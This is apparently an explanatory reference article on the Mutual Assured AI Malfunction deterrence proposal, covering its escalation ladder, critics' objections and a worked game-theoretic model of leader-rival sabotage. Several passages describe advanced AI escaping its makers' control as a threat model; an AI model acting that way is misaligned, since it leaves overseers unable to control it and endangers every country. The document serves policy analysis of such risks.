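# Game-theoretic assessments of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

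## What the proposal says and how it differs from nuclear deterrence

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a condition in which each major power expects its rivals to sabotage any bid it makes for dominance through artificial intelligence. This expectation is supposed to deter each power from making the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the term in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a national security paper published that March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies AI training data. The paper also covers keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and national competitiveness, but most of the debate since has been about deterrence.

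That debate depends on what governments would do when each must consider the other's response. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations, and strategists have applied it to nuclear weapons since the early Cold War.

### From a rival's superintelligence to the threat of sabotage

A leading state may race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and a rival may sabotage its project. If the leader succeeds and keeps control of the AI, it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other state, even a nuclear-armed one, could resist it. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this a "strategic monopoly" and compare the holder to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If the leader succeeds but loses control, the AI endangers every country. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presents this as a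 dilemma in which both outcomes threaten the rival. The rival therefore has reason to stop the project whichever outcome is more likely.

In a podcast interview for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks gave examples of AI capabilities that could provoke sabotage. AI that made the oceans transparent would expose nuclear submarines, and AI that designed a good missile shield would weaken any remaining retaliatory force. He did not think every dangerous capability would provoke sabotage. Expert-level virology, for instance, mostly helps terrorists, so he expected superpowers to cooperate to keep it from spreading.

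The rival also has reason not to wait. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the final stage of development to involve an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development in which many AIs design the next generation. In the interview, Hendrycks imagined a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly had 100,000 world-class ones, working around the clock at a hundred times human speed. A lead of a few months at the start of this process could become an enormous gap in capability by the end.

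In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states have the means as well as the motive for sabotage. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters so large and hot that they cannot easily be built underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. If the leader's government also knows this, it should expect the rival to stop its bid, so it has little reason to make one. The threat of sabotage could then be enough without an attack.

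Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the proposal's early critics, restate the argument in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, with the United States as leader and China as rival. They make explicit that the conclusion depends on the leader preferring a slower, negotiated pace of development to the risk of war. They also point out that the argument depends on what governments believe. If Chinese leaders doubted that superintelligence would bring domination, they would have little reason to risk a war over it, however real the danger was.

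### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging an act by influencing what the other side expects to happen if it acts. In an example from Hendrycks's interview, China and the United States could each damage the other's power grid, but each holds back because it expects retaliation in kind.

Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act. Nuclear retaliation cannot save the cities already hit, but the prospect of it makes a first strike ruinous for the attacker. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. A burglar who sees a vault he cannot open goes home, whether or not the police are near. MAIM relies mainly on denial, because the state leading in AI stands to lose mainly the project itself.

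A threat is credible if its target expects the threatener to carry it out, because the threatener could do so and, if defied, would prefer to. A threat of nuclear war over a fishing dispute is not credible, because the war would harm the threatener far more than losing the dispute would.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. If everyone drives on the left, for example, no driver gains by switching to the right. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player. In the simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Hendrycks and his co-authors want a different equilibrium, in which both sides keep the ability to sabotage and neither uses it, because neither bids for dominance.

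### The escalation ladder and its upkeep

An escalation ladder ranks hostile acts by severity, so that a state can increase pressure gradually. The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* starts with espionage, which does no damage but lets a rival learn what the leading state is doing. It then rises through covert sabotage of the AI project, overt cyberattacks on datacenters or their power supply, physical (kinetic) attacks, and finally broader hostilities that extend beyond AI. The paper uses the term "maiming attacks" for attacks on the project itself, from covert sabotage to missile strikes.

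Deterrence under MAIM depends mostly on the lower rungs. A government that could only bomb a datacenter or do nothing would often do nothing, and its opponent would know it. Hendrycks said in the interview that states should want a deterrent that is credible and "minimally escalatory", and he thought kinetic strikes would be unnecessary. Small attacks can also signal to the leader that it has crossed a line when other communication has failed. But the lower rungs exist only while AI projects are easy to penetrate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an academic paper that considers MAIM as an alternative to racing, warns that projects may become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on missiles alone, which the paper calls dangerously unstable.

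For that reason, much of the proposal is about maintaining deterrence. It says states should agree on the escalation ladder beforehand, so that none mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. They should build datacenters far from cities, so that an attack on one does not kill civilians or cut off their power. Hendrycks compares this with "city avoidance", the later Cold War idea of aiming nuclear weapons at military bases instead of cities. States should also avoid hardening their projects against sabotage, whether by burying, defending or dispersing them or by improving their security. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. More ambitious measures include datacenter inspections, some of them done by AI, and joint off-switches that would let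 more than one state halt a project.

A state can expand its spying and prepare cyberattacks without agreement from other states. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM require no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

The same paper also recommends that developers guard their model weights (the files that contain a trained AI) like classified intelligence, so that terrorists cannot steal them. Since deterrence depends on states being able to sabotage each other's AI projects, the paper's advice as a whole calls for security that can stop a criminal gang but not a superpower. Hendrycks thinks companies will stay in that range by default, because security that could stop a superpower would take many years to build and would make them less competitive.

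### A forecast and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a descriptive claim, that states will behave in this way, and a normative one, that they should preserve the conditions that make them do so. Wildeford and Delaney fairly complain that the paper blurs the two. The descriptive claim is also unclear about when MAIM applies. According to the paper, MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers and is the default regime. In their TIME essay *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published the same week, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that they expected it to "become the default regime" as nations wake up to the possibility. Later that month Hendrycks told Lawfare that he was describing where the world might be later, not saying that China currently talked in these terms.

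His reply with Khoja in September 2025 changed the claim again. It describes the default as "unstructured preemption", in which states lash out at each other's projects based on poor information, and MAIM as something careful policy could turn that default into. This version is easier to defend but predicts less, because if states sabotaged one another without warning or agreed limits, the forecast of sabotage would be correct even though deterrence had failed.

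A defender of the proposal, commenting beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, conceded that the paper could have been clearer and distinguished what MAIM describes from what it recommends. In the defender's account, it describes some fortunate facts: frontier projects need huge concentrations of computing power, states can watch and cripple them, and a large gap in capability would give states a motive to do so. It also recommends that states keep their projects mutually vulnerable even when technology would let them escape that vulnerability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible international arrangements for AI, is more cautious about the descriptive claim, saying only that a regime of threatened sabotage "may be a default" and that its stability would require each side to have enough visibility and enough capability to sabotage.

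The Center for AI Safety Action Fund promotes the recommendation, presenting the paper with a statement that "policymakers must put this strategy into action". The facts that the commenter called fortunate may be temporary, as the comment allows. If they are, the recommendation matters more each year, because states would have to choose to keep a vulnerability they now have by accident.

### What nuclear deterrence had

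The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. Because each side had this ability, called a secure second strike, neither could gain by launching first.

MAD deters the use of weapons that both sides already own, while MAIM deters states from building something that neither has yet. A state acting under MAIM tries to prevent the danger before it fully develops, rather than punishing an attack afterward as it would under MAD. MAD has lasted for decades, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja propose that MAIM hold for "some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better.

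Sabotage of nuclear programmes is a closer historical parallel to MAIM than nuclear deterrence is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists Allied operations against Nazi Germany's programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise compare MAIM with American action against Iran. These cases show that states do attack projects they fear, but they are weaker evidence about whether a state would attack an equal's project. Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States, while MAIM concerns great powers that can destroy each other.

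Wildeford and Delaney make the most systematic comparison with MAD. They name seven features that made nuclear retaliation highly likely and ask whether AI has them.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | In the case of AI | Wildeford and Delaney's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Missing | Progress comes in small steps, none of which resembles a launch |
| An attack that is plain to see | Missing | Developers could conceal or scatter a project, and outsiders may misjudge even an open one |
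| Clear attribution | Missing | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Doubtful | Nobody knows whether future AI attacks could break it |
| Retaliation very likely succeeds | Doubtful | Cyberattacks may fall short, and owners can rebuild datacenters or move the work |
| Weapons that stay under control | Doubtful | Advanced AI may escape its makers |
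| Both sides understand the situation | Missing | Governments do not yet operate on MAIM's principles |

*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers a different checklist, based on the general conditions for deterrence.

Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND makes a more basic objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He argues that peace held because both sides had a secure second strike, so neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would base order on a standing threat of first strikes. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw the same lesson from the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* and recommend resilience.

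Mazarr is right about who moves first, but MAIM only partly inverts MAD. MAD also required cities to remain vulnerable, and the 1972 treaty helped keep them so. Under MAIM, AI projects must remain vulnerable instead. As the commenter beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay observed, sabotaging a rival's project does not generally stop that rival from sabotaging yours, so both sides would still be able to attack, much as missile submarines ensured in the Cold War. But MAIM lacks the Cold War's clear moment for attacking. A nuclear power could wait for the other side to attack first, whereas a state that waits for proof under MAIM may act too late.

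### Which objections survive the reply

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. They say MAIM is pre-emption and needs neither retaliation nor attribution. In their account, a state disrupts a project because it sees an imminent threat, and the prospect of disruption deters whether or not the victim can identify the culprit. Critics had some reason to judge MAIM as retaliation, since *Superintelligence Strategy* says that a state bidding for dominance can expect a "retaliatory response", and the TIME essay says that a destabilising project "will provoke retaliation". "Pre-emption" is also imprecise. Strategists usually keep that term for an attack on an enemy believed to be about to strike, and call an attack that stops a rival from becoming stronger later preventive. Most maiming attacks would be preventive, which is the word the original paper uses.

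Wording aside, the reply answers Wildeford and Delaney's objection about attribution as they state it. They worry about untraceable attacks that use AI, whereas MAIM is about attacks on AI projects. If anything, untraceable sabotage is safer for the saboteur, because the victim doesn't know whom to retaliate against. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to signal that the leader has crossed a line, and a leader that mistakes sabotage for a software fault won't receive that signal.

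The reply also answers the objection that the ability to retaliate may not survive a first strike, but the rival's means of sabotage must still survive until it uses them. Mazarr points out that a leader that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. The reply also doesn't address the leader's ability to deter sabotage by threatening retaliation, even though MAIM itself may not need retaliation.

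The risk of losing control separates AI projects from nuclear warheads, which do nothing until someone launches them. This difference hardly counts against MAIM, because the danger that a project will escape its makers' control is half of a rival's reason for stopping it. Wildeford and Delaney share this worry.

The other four objections still apply, and three of them are stronger against a preventive threat than against a retaliatory one. The clearest of the three is doubt about whether an attack would succeed. A state that deters by punishment can miss some of its targets, since the damage from the rest may still be unbearable. Deterrence by denial depends on the chance that sabotage will stop the project, so a leader that thinks it can rebuild quickly has much less to fear. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that projects are vulnerable today, but that could change with advances in engineering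 and security.

The lack of a red line also matters more when a state must act early, because it is responding to a judgment about the future rather than a missile in flight. Hendrycks and Khoja name the intelligence recursion as one red line and defend some vagueness about the rest. They note that American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and that no rival has tried to find out. This is a reasonable defence of a vague threshold, but it does not help a rival that cannot tell how close a project has come to it.

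*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, argues that MAIM depends on whether states can see each other's AI progress. Hendrycks and Khoja grant that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they attribute the problem to superintelligence races in general. They may well be right about the cause, but a deterrent that depends on seeing a rival's progress still works badly when that progress cannot be seen.

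Deterrence requires mutual understanding, since a threat that the other side has never considered cannot restrain it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many American national security analysts already know the argument and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert to it. Mazarr, writing later, saw no sign that either government was thinking in these terms. He reported that Chinese experts mostly expected a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Wildeford and Delaney qualify their own verdict with "not (yet)". Of the four surviving objections, the lack of mutual understanding is the one that governments could remove simply by talking to each other.

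## The proposal written as a game

Hendrycks and colleagues make their case in prose and do not specify what chance of success sabotage needs to deter anyone, or how much a rival would pay to carry it out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a mathematical study of competition between AI firms, says only that the proposal outlines how a threat of sabotage might sustain cooperation.

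A small game can supply the missing conditions. The one below is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary.

### Moves, payoffs and the rival's condition

The leader moves first. It either races for superintelligence or refrains, which means continuing slower development that the rival accepts. The rival sees this choice without error. If the leader races, the rival either sabotages the project or waits.

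Each outcome has a payoff for each player, a number that measures how much that player values it. The leader receives G if its race succeeds, r if it refrains, and −k if sabotage stops the project. The rival receives 0 if the leader refrains and loses D if the leader's race succeeds. Sabotage lowers the rival's payoff by c whether or not it works, and it stops the project with probability s. In the example, G = 10, r = 2, k = 10, D = 10, c = 3.5 and s = 0.7.

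The leader must predict the rival's response before choosing, so the solution starts from the last move. Suppose the race has begun. If the rival waits, it loses D. If it sabotages, it pays c and still loses D whenever the sabotage fails, which happens with probability 1 − s. Its expected loss is then c + (1 − s)D. Sabotage is worthwhile if this is no more than D, which simplifies to:

sD ≥ c

For the rival to carry out its threat, sabotage must prevent an expected loss at least as great as the loss it causes the rival. In the example, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 7 and causes a loss of 3.5. The rival loses 6.5 on average if it acts and 10 if it waits, so it would carry out the threat.

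### The leader's condition

A leader that expects sabotage compares r with the average result of a race under attack. The race succeeds with probability 1 − s and brings G. It fails with probability s and costs k. The leader refrains if r is at least (1 − s)G − sk, which rearranges to:

s ≥ (G − r) / (G + k)

The numerator is what the leader gives up by refraining, and the denominator is the difference between the best and worst results of racing. In the example, the required s is 8/20, or 0.4, and the actual s is well above that, at 0.7. Racing has an expected payoff of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, compared with 2 for refraining, so the leader refrains and no sabotage occurs.

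This condition is a standard result about deterrence and is not specific to AI. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), which studies how alliances vote on whether to respond to an attack, derives a threshold for an aggressor with nothing to gain from peace. That threshold is the benefit of attacking divided by the sum of that benefit and the loss from being punished. Setting r to zero in the leader's condition gives the same fraction, G/(G + k).

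If a sabotaged leader loses only its hoped-for gain, then k = 0 and the threat is pure deterrence by denial. The required s rises to 8/10, or 0.8. Racing yields 3 on average, which is more than 2, so the threat does not deter the leader even though the rival would still carry it out.

The two conditions divide the possible values of s into three ranges. In the baseline example, the rival has no reason to act if s is below 0.35, and the leader races undisturbed. If s is between 0.35 and 0.4, the leader races and the rival sabotages it. Above 0.4, the leader refrains. With k = 0, the middle range stretches from 0.35 to 0.8, so a threat too weak to deter the leader may still be strong enough to start a conflict. Something like this middle range appears in the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes in *Refining MAIM*. The teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other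 in secret, and both AI programmes continued more slowly. Abecassis warns that he has seen only a limited number of these exercises.

Solving the game from the end also excludes bluffs. Suppose the leader promises fierce retaliation, which raises c to 8. The rival would then lose 8 by sabotaging and could expect to save only 7. "The leader refrains, and the rival would sabotage a race" is still a Nash equilibrium, because the leader gains nothing by racing into an attack and the rival loses nothing by planning an attack it never has to make. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026), a paper on deterring hostile acts short of war, uses a stricter test because of this weakness. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each player's plan must remain its best choice from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. The rival's plan fails this test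 because sabotage would leave it worse off once the leader had raced, so a leader who recognizes the bluff will race.

### What moves each quantity

| Quantity | What it stands for | What raises it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Leader's gain from a race that nobody stops | Evidence that a lead would be decisive | Evidence that developers could lose control |
| r | Value of the slower development that the rival permits | Shared benefits, and proof that the rival is holding back too | Secret racing by the rival |
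| k | Leader's loss when sabotage stops its project | Attacks that reach beyond the project | Backups and spare computing capacity |
| D | Rival's loss if the leader succeeds, as the rival sees it | Wider awareness of the danger | Believable promises not to exploit a lead |
| c | Rival's cost of sabotage, including any retaliation | Leader's threats to retaliate | Remote datacentres and agreed limits on escalation |
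| s | Probability that sabotage stops the project | Few, large and poorly secured sites | Burial, dispersal and better security |

Deterrence works best when G and c are low and the other four are high. G is net of the risk that the AI escapes its makers' control, so a leader that takes this risk seriously has a smaller G. D depends on the rival's beliefs, so it is near zero if the rival thinks superintelligence is impossible.

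In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney lists policies for two opposed camps, and both sets of policies act on the same parameters in the table. For people who would rather have MAIM than an American race, he suggests remote datacentres (lower c), holding back from the highest level of cybersecurity (higher s), making China more aware of the risks of racing (higher D) and preparing contingency plans for sabotage. For people who prefer an American race, he suggests hardening and distributing the datacentres (lower s), reassuring China that the United States will not crush it (lower D) and promising severe retaliation for any attack (higher c).

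Some measures strengthen deterrence in one way and weaken it in another. Building datacentres far from cities makes sabotage safer for the rival, which strengthens its threat, but it also spares the leader civilian deaths and power cuts, which may lower k. With s at 0.7, the leader's condition holds as long as k is above about 1.4, so in the example sabotage could be much less harmful and still deter.

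The value of r deserves more attention than it has received in the debate. Under pure denial (k = 0), the required s is 1 − r/G, so the better a leader's alternative to racing, the lower the s needed for deterrence. If permitted development were worth 5 instead of 2, the required s would fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

The game models a threat in only one direction, but MAIM is mutual, so both conditions must also hold with the roles exchanged. *Against racing to AGI* describes the intended result as a reciprocal slowdown. If only one side slowed down, refraining would mean being overtaken, and r could be negative. At r = −5, the required s in the baseline example is 0.75, and the leader races even though the sabotage is unchanged.

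### Abecassis's seven conditions

Each condition on Abecassis's checklist, which draws on work by Michael Mazarr and others, matches a quantity in the game or an assumption behind it.

| Condition for deterrence | Counterpart in the game |
|---|---|
| 1. The unwanted action always crosses the red line | The leader has two moves, so every path to superintelligence counts as racing |
| 2. The deterring state can monitor the red line | The rival sees the leader's choice without error |
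| 3. It can communicate the red line clearly | Both players know which acts count as racing |
| 4. Its capability is credible | The leader knows s, and s is high enough |
| 5. Its will is credible | sD ≥ c |
| 6. The threat outweighs the possible net gains | s ≥ (G − r)/(G + k) |
| 7. The deterred state responds to costs and benefits | The leader picks the higher expected payoff |

Abecassis considers MAIM's main fault to be its lack of clear, monitorable red lines. The game assumes that the first three conditions hold, so its favourable result in the baseline example does not rebut his criticism. He objects to the first condition, much as Wildeford and Delaney do, on the grounds that progress comes in small steps. A state can exploit this by never taking a step big enough to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. General progress in programming also brings a model closer to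 doing AI research, whether or not anyone intends it. In the game's terms, there may be no clear boundary between racing and refraining.

The game is more useful on the fourth and sixth conditions. Abecassis suspects that sabotage would only delay a project, and he argues that denial may be too weak a deterrent unless it nearly guarantees failure. For pure denial, his argument fits the formula whenever r is small relative to G, since 1 − r/G is then close to 1. But that judgment depends heavily on k. In the baseline example, sabotage that fails three times in ten is easily enough to deter. He recognizes this and expects that MAIM would have to rely on broader punishment, with a greater risk of escalation.

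Abecassis also points out that governments are often averse to risk, which may help deterrence. The game assumes that the leader cares only about the average payoff. In the pure-denial example, racing offers a 30% chance of 10 and a 70% chance of nothing, against a certain 2. Racing has the higher average, 3, but a cautious government might well take the 2. He acknowledges that fear could instead push governments towards racing if leaders come to believe that a rival will get there first.

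Delaney reduces the argument to three premises and assigns each a probability. He puts 70% on China expecting American superintelligence to disempower it, which corresponds to a large D. Given that, he puts 60% on China launching attacks that delay the American project by at least six months. Given both, he puts 60% on the United States backing down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM correctly describes what will happen.

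The second and third premises both depend on s, so news about how well sabotage works should change both. If it lowered each from 60% to 40%, the product would fall to 11%. Delaney's second premise also counts attacks that take place, while in the game a threat that works perfectly leads to no attack. He allows for this elsewhere in the essay, noting that an American government that expected to be attacked and to back down might do best not to race visibly.

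### The claim that MAIM has no equilibrium

The baseline game has a Nash equilibrium, and it is the peaceful one, in which the leader refrains and the rival would sabotage a race. Within days of the proposal's publication, one critic argued online that MAIM fails because it does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, which is wrong as a general claim. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose their moves at random.

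The critic gives each state three options: controlled development, an all-out race, and an attack on the other's project. Racing always beats controlled development, the critic argues, because winning the race might bring an unlimited payoff. If so, this shows only that the equilibrium contains no controlled development. An equilibrium can still exist, as in the minimal game when k = 0, where the leader races, the rival sabotages, and neither would do better by changing course alone. A better objection would be that the peaceful outcome is not an equilibrium for some payoffs. That is correct whenever either of the two conditions fails, and an unlimited G makes the leader's condition fail for any s short of certainty.

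The claim comes closer to being right if the rival cannot see what the leader is doing. If the baseline numbers stay the same but each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, no pair of fixed choices is stable. When the leader refrains, the rival prefers to wait, but when the rival waits, the leader prefers to race. When the leader races, the rival prefers to sabotage, which makes the leader prefer to refrain. There is still an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random with set probabilities.

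Even this cycle occurs only if a leader whose permitted work is sabotaged still does better than the −4 it would get from a sabotaged race. If sabotage hurts the leader just as badly when it does only permitted work, restraint doesn't protect it, so it races whatever the rival does. The rival then sabotages, and the game has a stable but hostile equilibrium in fixed choices.

Games about deterrence can lack an equilibrium. *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (2026) studies a contest in which an attacker and a defender divide their forces between several battlefields, and the attacker is deterred past a certain threshold. For low thresholds, deterrence holds in equilibrium. In a middle range, some versions of the game have no equilibrium even when the players can randomize their moves; in one worked example, this happens for every threshold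 from one half up to two thirds. The cause is a sudden jump in payoffs as the sides' mixtures of strategies cross the threshold. Nash's proof requires expected payoffs to change without jumps as the probabilities change, as they do in the minimal game. Showing that MAIM has no equilibrium would require finding such a jump in how states decide on sabotage, and the critic did not offer one.

### Models in which states can attack

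Philip Root's paper for RAND comes closest to a published formal model of MAIM, because its two players can sabotage each other. The first version of its game is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Each side does better by acting aggressively whatever the other does, so they end up sabotaging each other, although both would prefer mutual restraint. The players choose without seeing each other's move, so sabotage cannot be a response to racing, and a state gains no safety by holding back.

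Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" produced by AI breakthroughs. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is the hardest to reconcile with MAIM, because repetition should let a state reward past restraint by withholding sabotage. Conditions for cooperation appear only after Root includes the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and AI that its makers cannot control. His results are compatible with the minimal game, but together they suggest that the ability to sabotage does little for peace by itself. The leader in the minimal game holds back because it is confident that it will not be sabotaged if it does.

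*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) focuses on the rival's decision. In its games, the rival does not know whether the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten its survival. The United States can signal restraint, and the rival then chooses whether to start a preventive conflict. In the minimal game, a successful signal lowers D. With s = 0.7 and c = 3.5, the rival sabotages only if D is at least 5. If the rival would lose 10 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one, it would not sabotage if it thought the probability of aggression was below 0.5.

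An aggressive government would also want to send the same signal, however. Patell and Guest conclude that, for the signal to be convincing, such a government would have to lose more by breaking the promise than it could gain by exploiting its lead, and that gain might be enormous. They also show formally that a signal that would convince a rival if intentions were fixed may fail when intentions can change later. Their model and MAIM address the same danger, but a convincing signal would let the leader proceed without being attacked, whereas MAIM relies on the leader expecting an attack if it proceeds.

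### Models of racing and restraint

Most other recent models leave out sabotage and give conditions under which states would restrain themselves without it. They are still relevant to MAIM because the threat of sabotage is needed only if G is greater than r. If the danger of losing control is large enough, the leader has no reason to race, and the required s falls to zero.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay from 2026, models a race between two evenly matched sides. In its model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of catastrophe is low, but becomes a stag hunt once that probability reaches a threshold. In a stag hunt, each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. The threshold is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good,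 the threshold is 10%. It does not depend on how bad it is to lose to the other side, although arguments for racing often appeal to the fear of losing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) had already called the race a trust dilemma for similar reasons.

By the same reasoning, G in the minimal game depends on the risk of losing control. Suppose that a controlled success is worth 15 to the leader and a loss of control is worth −35. At a 10% risk of losing control, G is 10, as in the baseline example, and the required s is 0.4. At 20%, G drops to 5 and the required s to 0.2. At 26%, G equals r, and the leader has no reason to race even if no one threatens it.

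In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost. Suppose that arriving first is worth 10 and second 2, and that accelerating against a slower country raises the chance of arriving first from 50% to 80%. The extra 30 percentage points are worth 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 2.4. If the shared cost is below 2.4, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2.4, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, but mutual acceleration remains one too, so the countries must coordinate on restraint to get the better outcome.

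When the game repeats until someone succeeds, a country can threaten to accelerate forever if the other does so once. Abraham and colleagues find that this threat can sustain restraint if success is unlikely in any given round and steady progress brings large benefits in the meantime. The threat is weaker near the end of the race, when few rounds remain for punishment. Sabotage would be a stronger punishment at that point, since it could stop the country that accelerated.

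In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow the two states to be unequal. Each state either pauses, which makes its AI safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to do so. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas imply that both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value, each pauses even if the other races. Between these thresholds, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same.

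Greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable lowers both thresholds. Doubling the model's measure of that uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. When the states are unequal, the model also includes cases where the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to catch up. In these cases, a MAIM threat aimed only at the frontrunner would not target the state that is racing. Roussel and colleagues count *Superintelligence Strategy* among the proposed ways to get both states to pause, but neither state in their model can sabotage the other.

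Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result. His players are already racing, and each must decide when to deploy its AI. If the first AI deployed is uncontrollable, both players suffer equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting. Suppose that deploying lowers a player's payoff by 1, the AI has an even chance of being safe, and the loser of the race gets nothing. A player will then deploy once the prize exceeds 2. If catastrophe lowers each player's payoff by 10, deployment is not worth its risks until the prize exceeds 12. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", and it grows as catastrophe gets worse.

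Tan's model conflicts with the previous three because it assumes that a state cannot lower the chance of catastrophe by holding back, as it can in those models, since the other side will deploy an equally dangerous AI anyway. He concludes that the logic of nuclear deterrence does not apply to AI, because the loser of an AI race would have no credible way to strike back.

MAIM would change that assumption, because the rival would act before the leader succeeded. In the same example, a player who waits faces an expected loss of 5 from catastrophe. If that player could stop the other side's deployment 70% of the time, the expected loss would fall to 1.5, so sabotage would be worth up to 3.5. The loss from catastrophe no longer cancels out, and a worse catastrophe gives a stronger reason to sabotage. Tan's result is a good argument against expecting shared danger alone to stop a race that is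 under way, but it is a weaker argument against a threat of sabotage that works.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. When risk is low, the only equilibrium is racing. When it is high, the only equilibrium is "pacing", in which a firm in front stops at some point to let safety or its competitor catch up. At intermediate risk, either can be an equilibrium. Faster safety research and greater patience both favour pacing. Fudenberg and Koh study firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

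In their last extension, the one most relevant to the minimal game, a firm's progress stays hidden from the other firm for a fixed time. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before the other responds, and the harder pacing is to sustain. In the minimal game, the rival sees a race as soon as it starts. With a long enough delay, the leader could finish before the rival knew there was a race to sabotage.

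## How decisive being first would be

In the minimal game, the leader gains G if nobody stops it from reaching superintelligence first, and the rival loses D. Both values depend on how decisive being first would be. MAIM works only if D is large, because a rival with little to lose would not risk an attack. But most of what raises D also raises G, and a leader with more to gain is harder to deter.

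### Decisive leads and bearable ones

Wildeford and Delaney note that a decisive strategic advantage would let its holder attack any other state without fear of reprisal. Even a very large lead can fall short of this. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea in a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads and a vastly larger economy, but it cannot safely invade North Korea and has not stopped it from developing nuclear weapons.

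Hendrycks and Khoja call many traditional military inequalities "costly but bearable" and argue that sole access to superintelligence would be different. They emphasize how quickly the superintelligence's owner could develop and field new weapons more than they emphasize any particular weapon.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, published shortly before the MAIM proposal, Katzke and Futerman name two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Military power must grow extremely fast or in a single jump, because other states could match a gradual gain or interfere with it. The new capability must also defeat nuclear deterrence. If AI spread through economies gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the first country to develop it would not necessarily gain such an advantage.

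### How the stakes change the game

Suppose that G and D are equal, and call their common value the stakes. The other quantities keep their baseline values of r = 2, k = 10, c = 3.5 and s = 0.7.

| Stakes (G = D) | Loss that sabotage prevents, on average (it costs 3.5) | Leader's average payoff from racing under attack (refraining pays 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | −5.8 | The rival would not attack, so the leader races |
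| 10 | 7 | −4 | The leader refrains |
| 25 | 17.5 | 0.5 | The leader refrains |
| 100 | 70 | 23 | The leader races and the rival sabotages |

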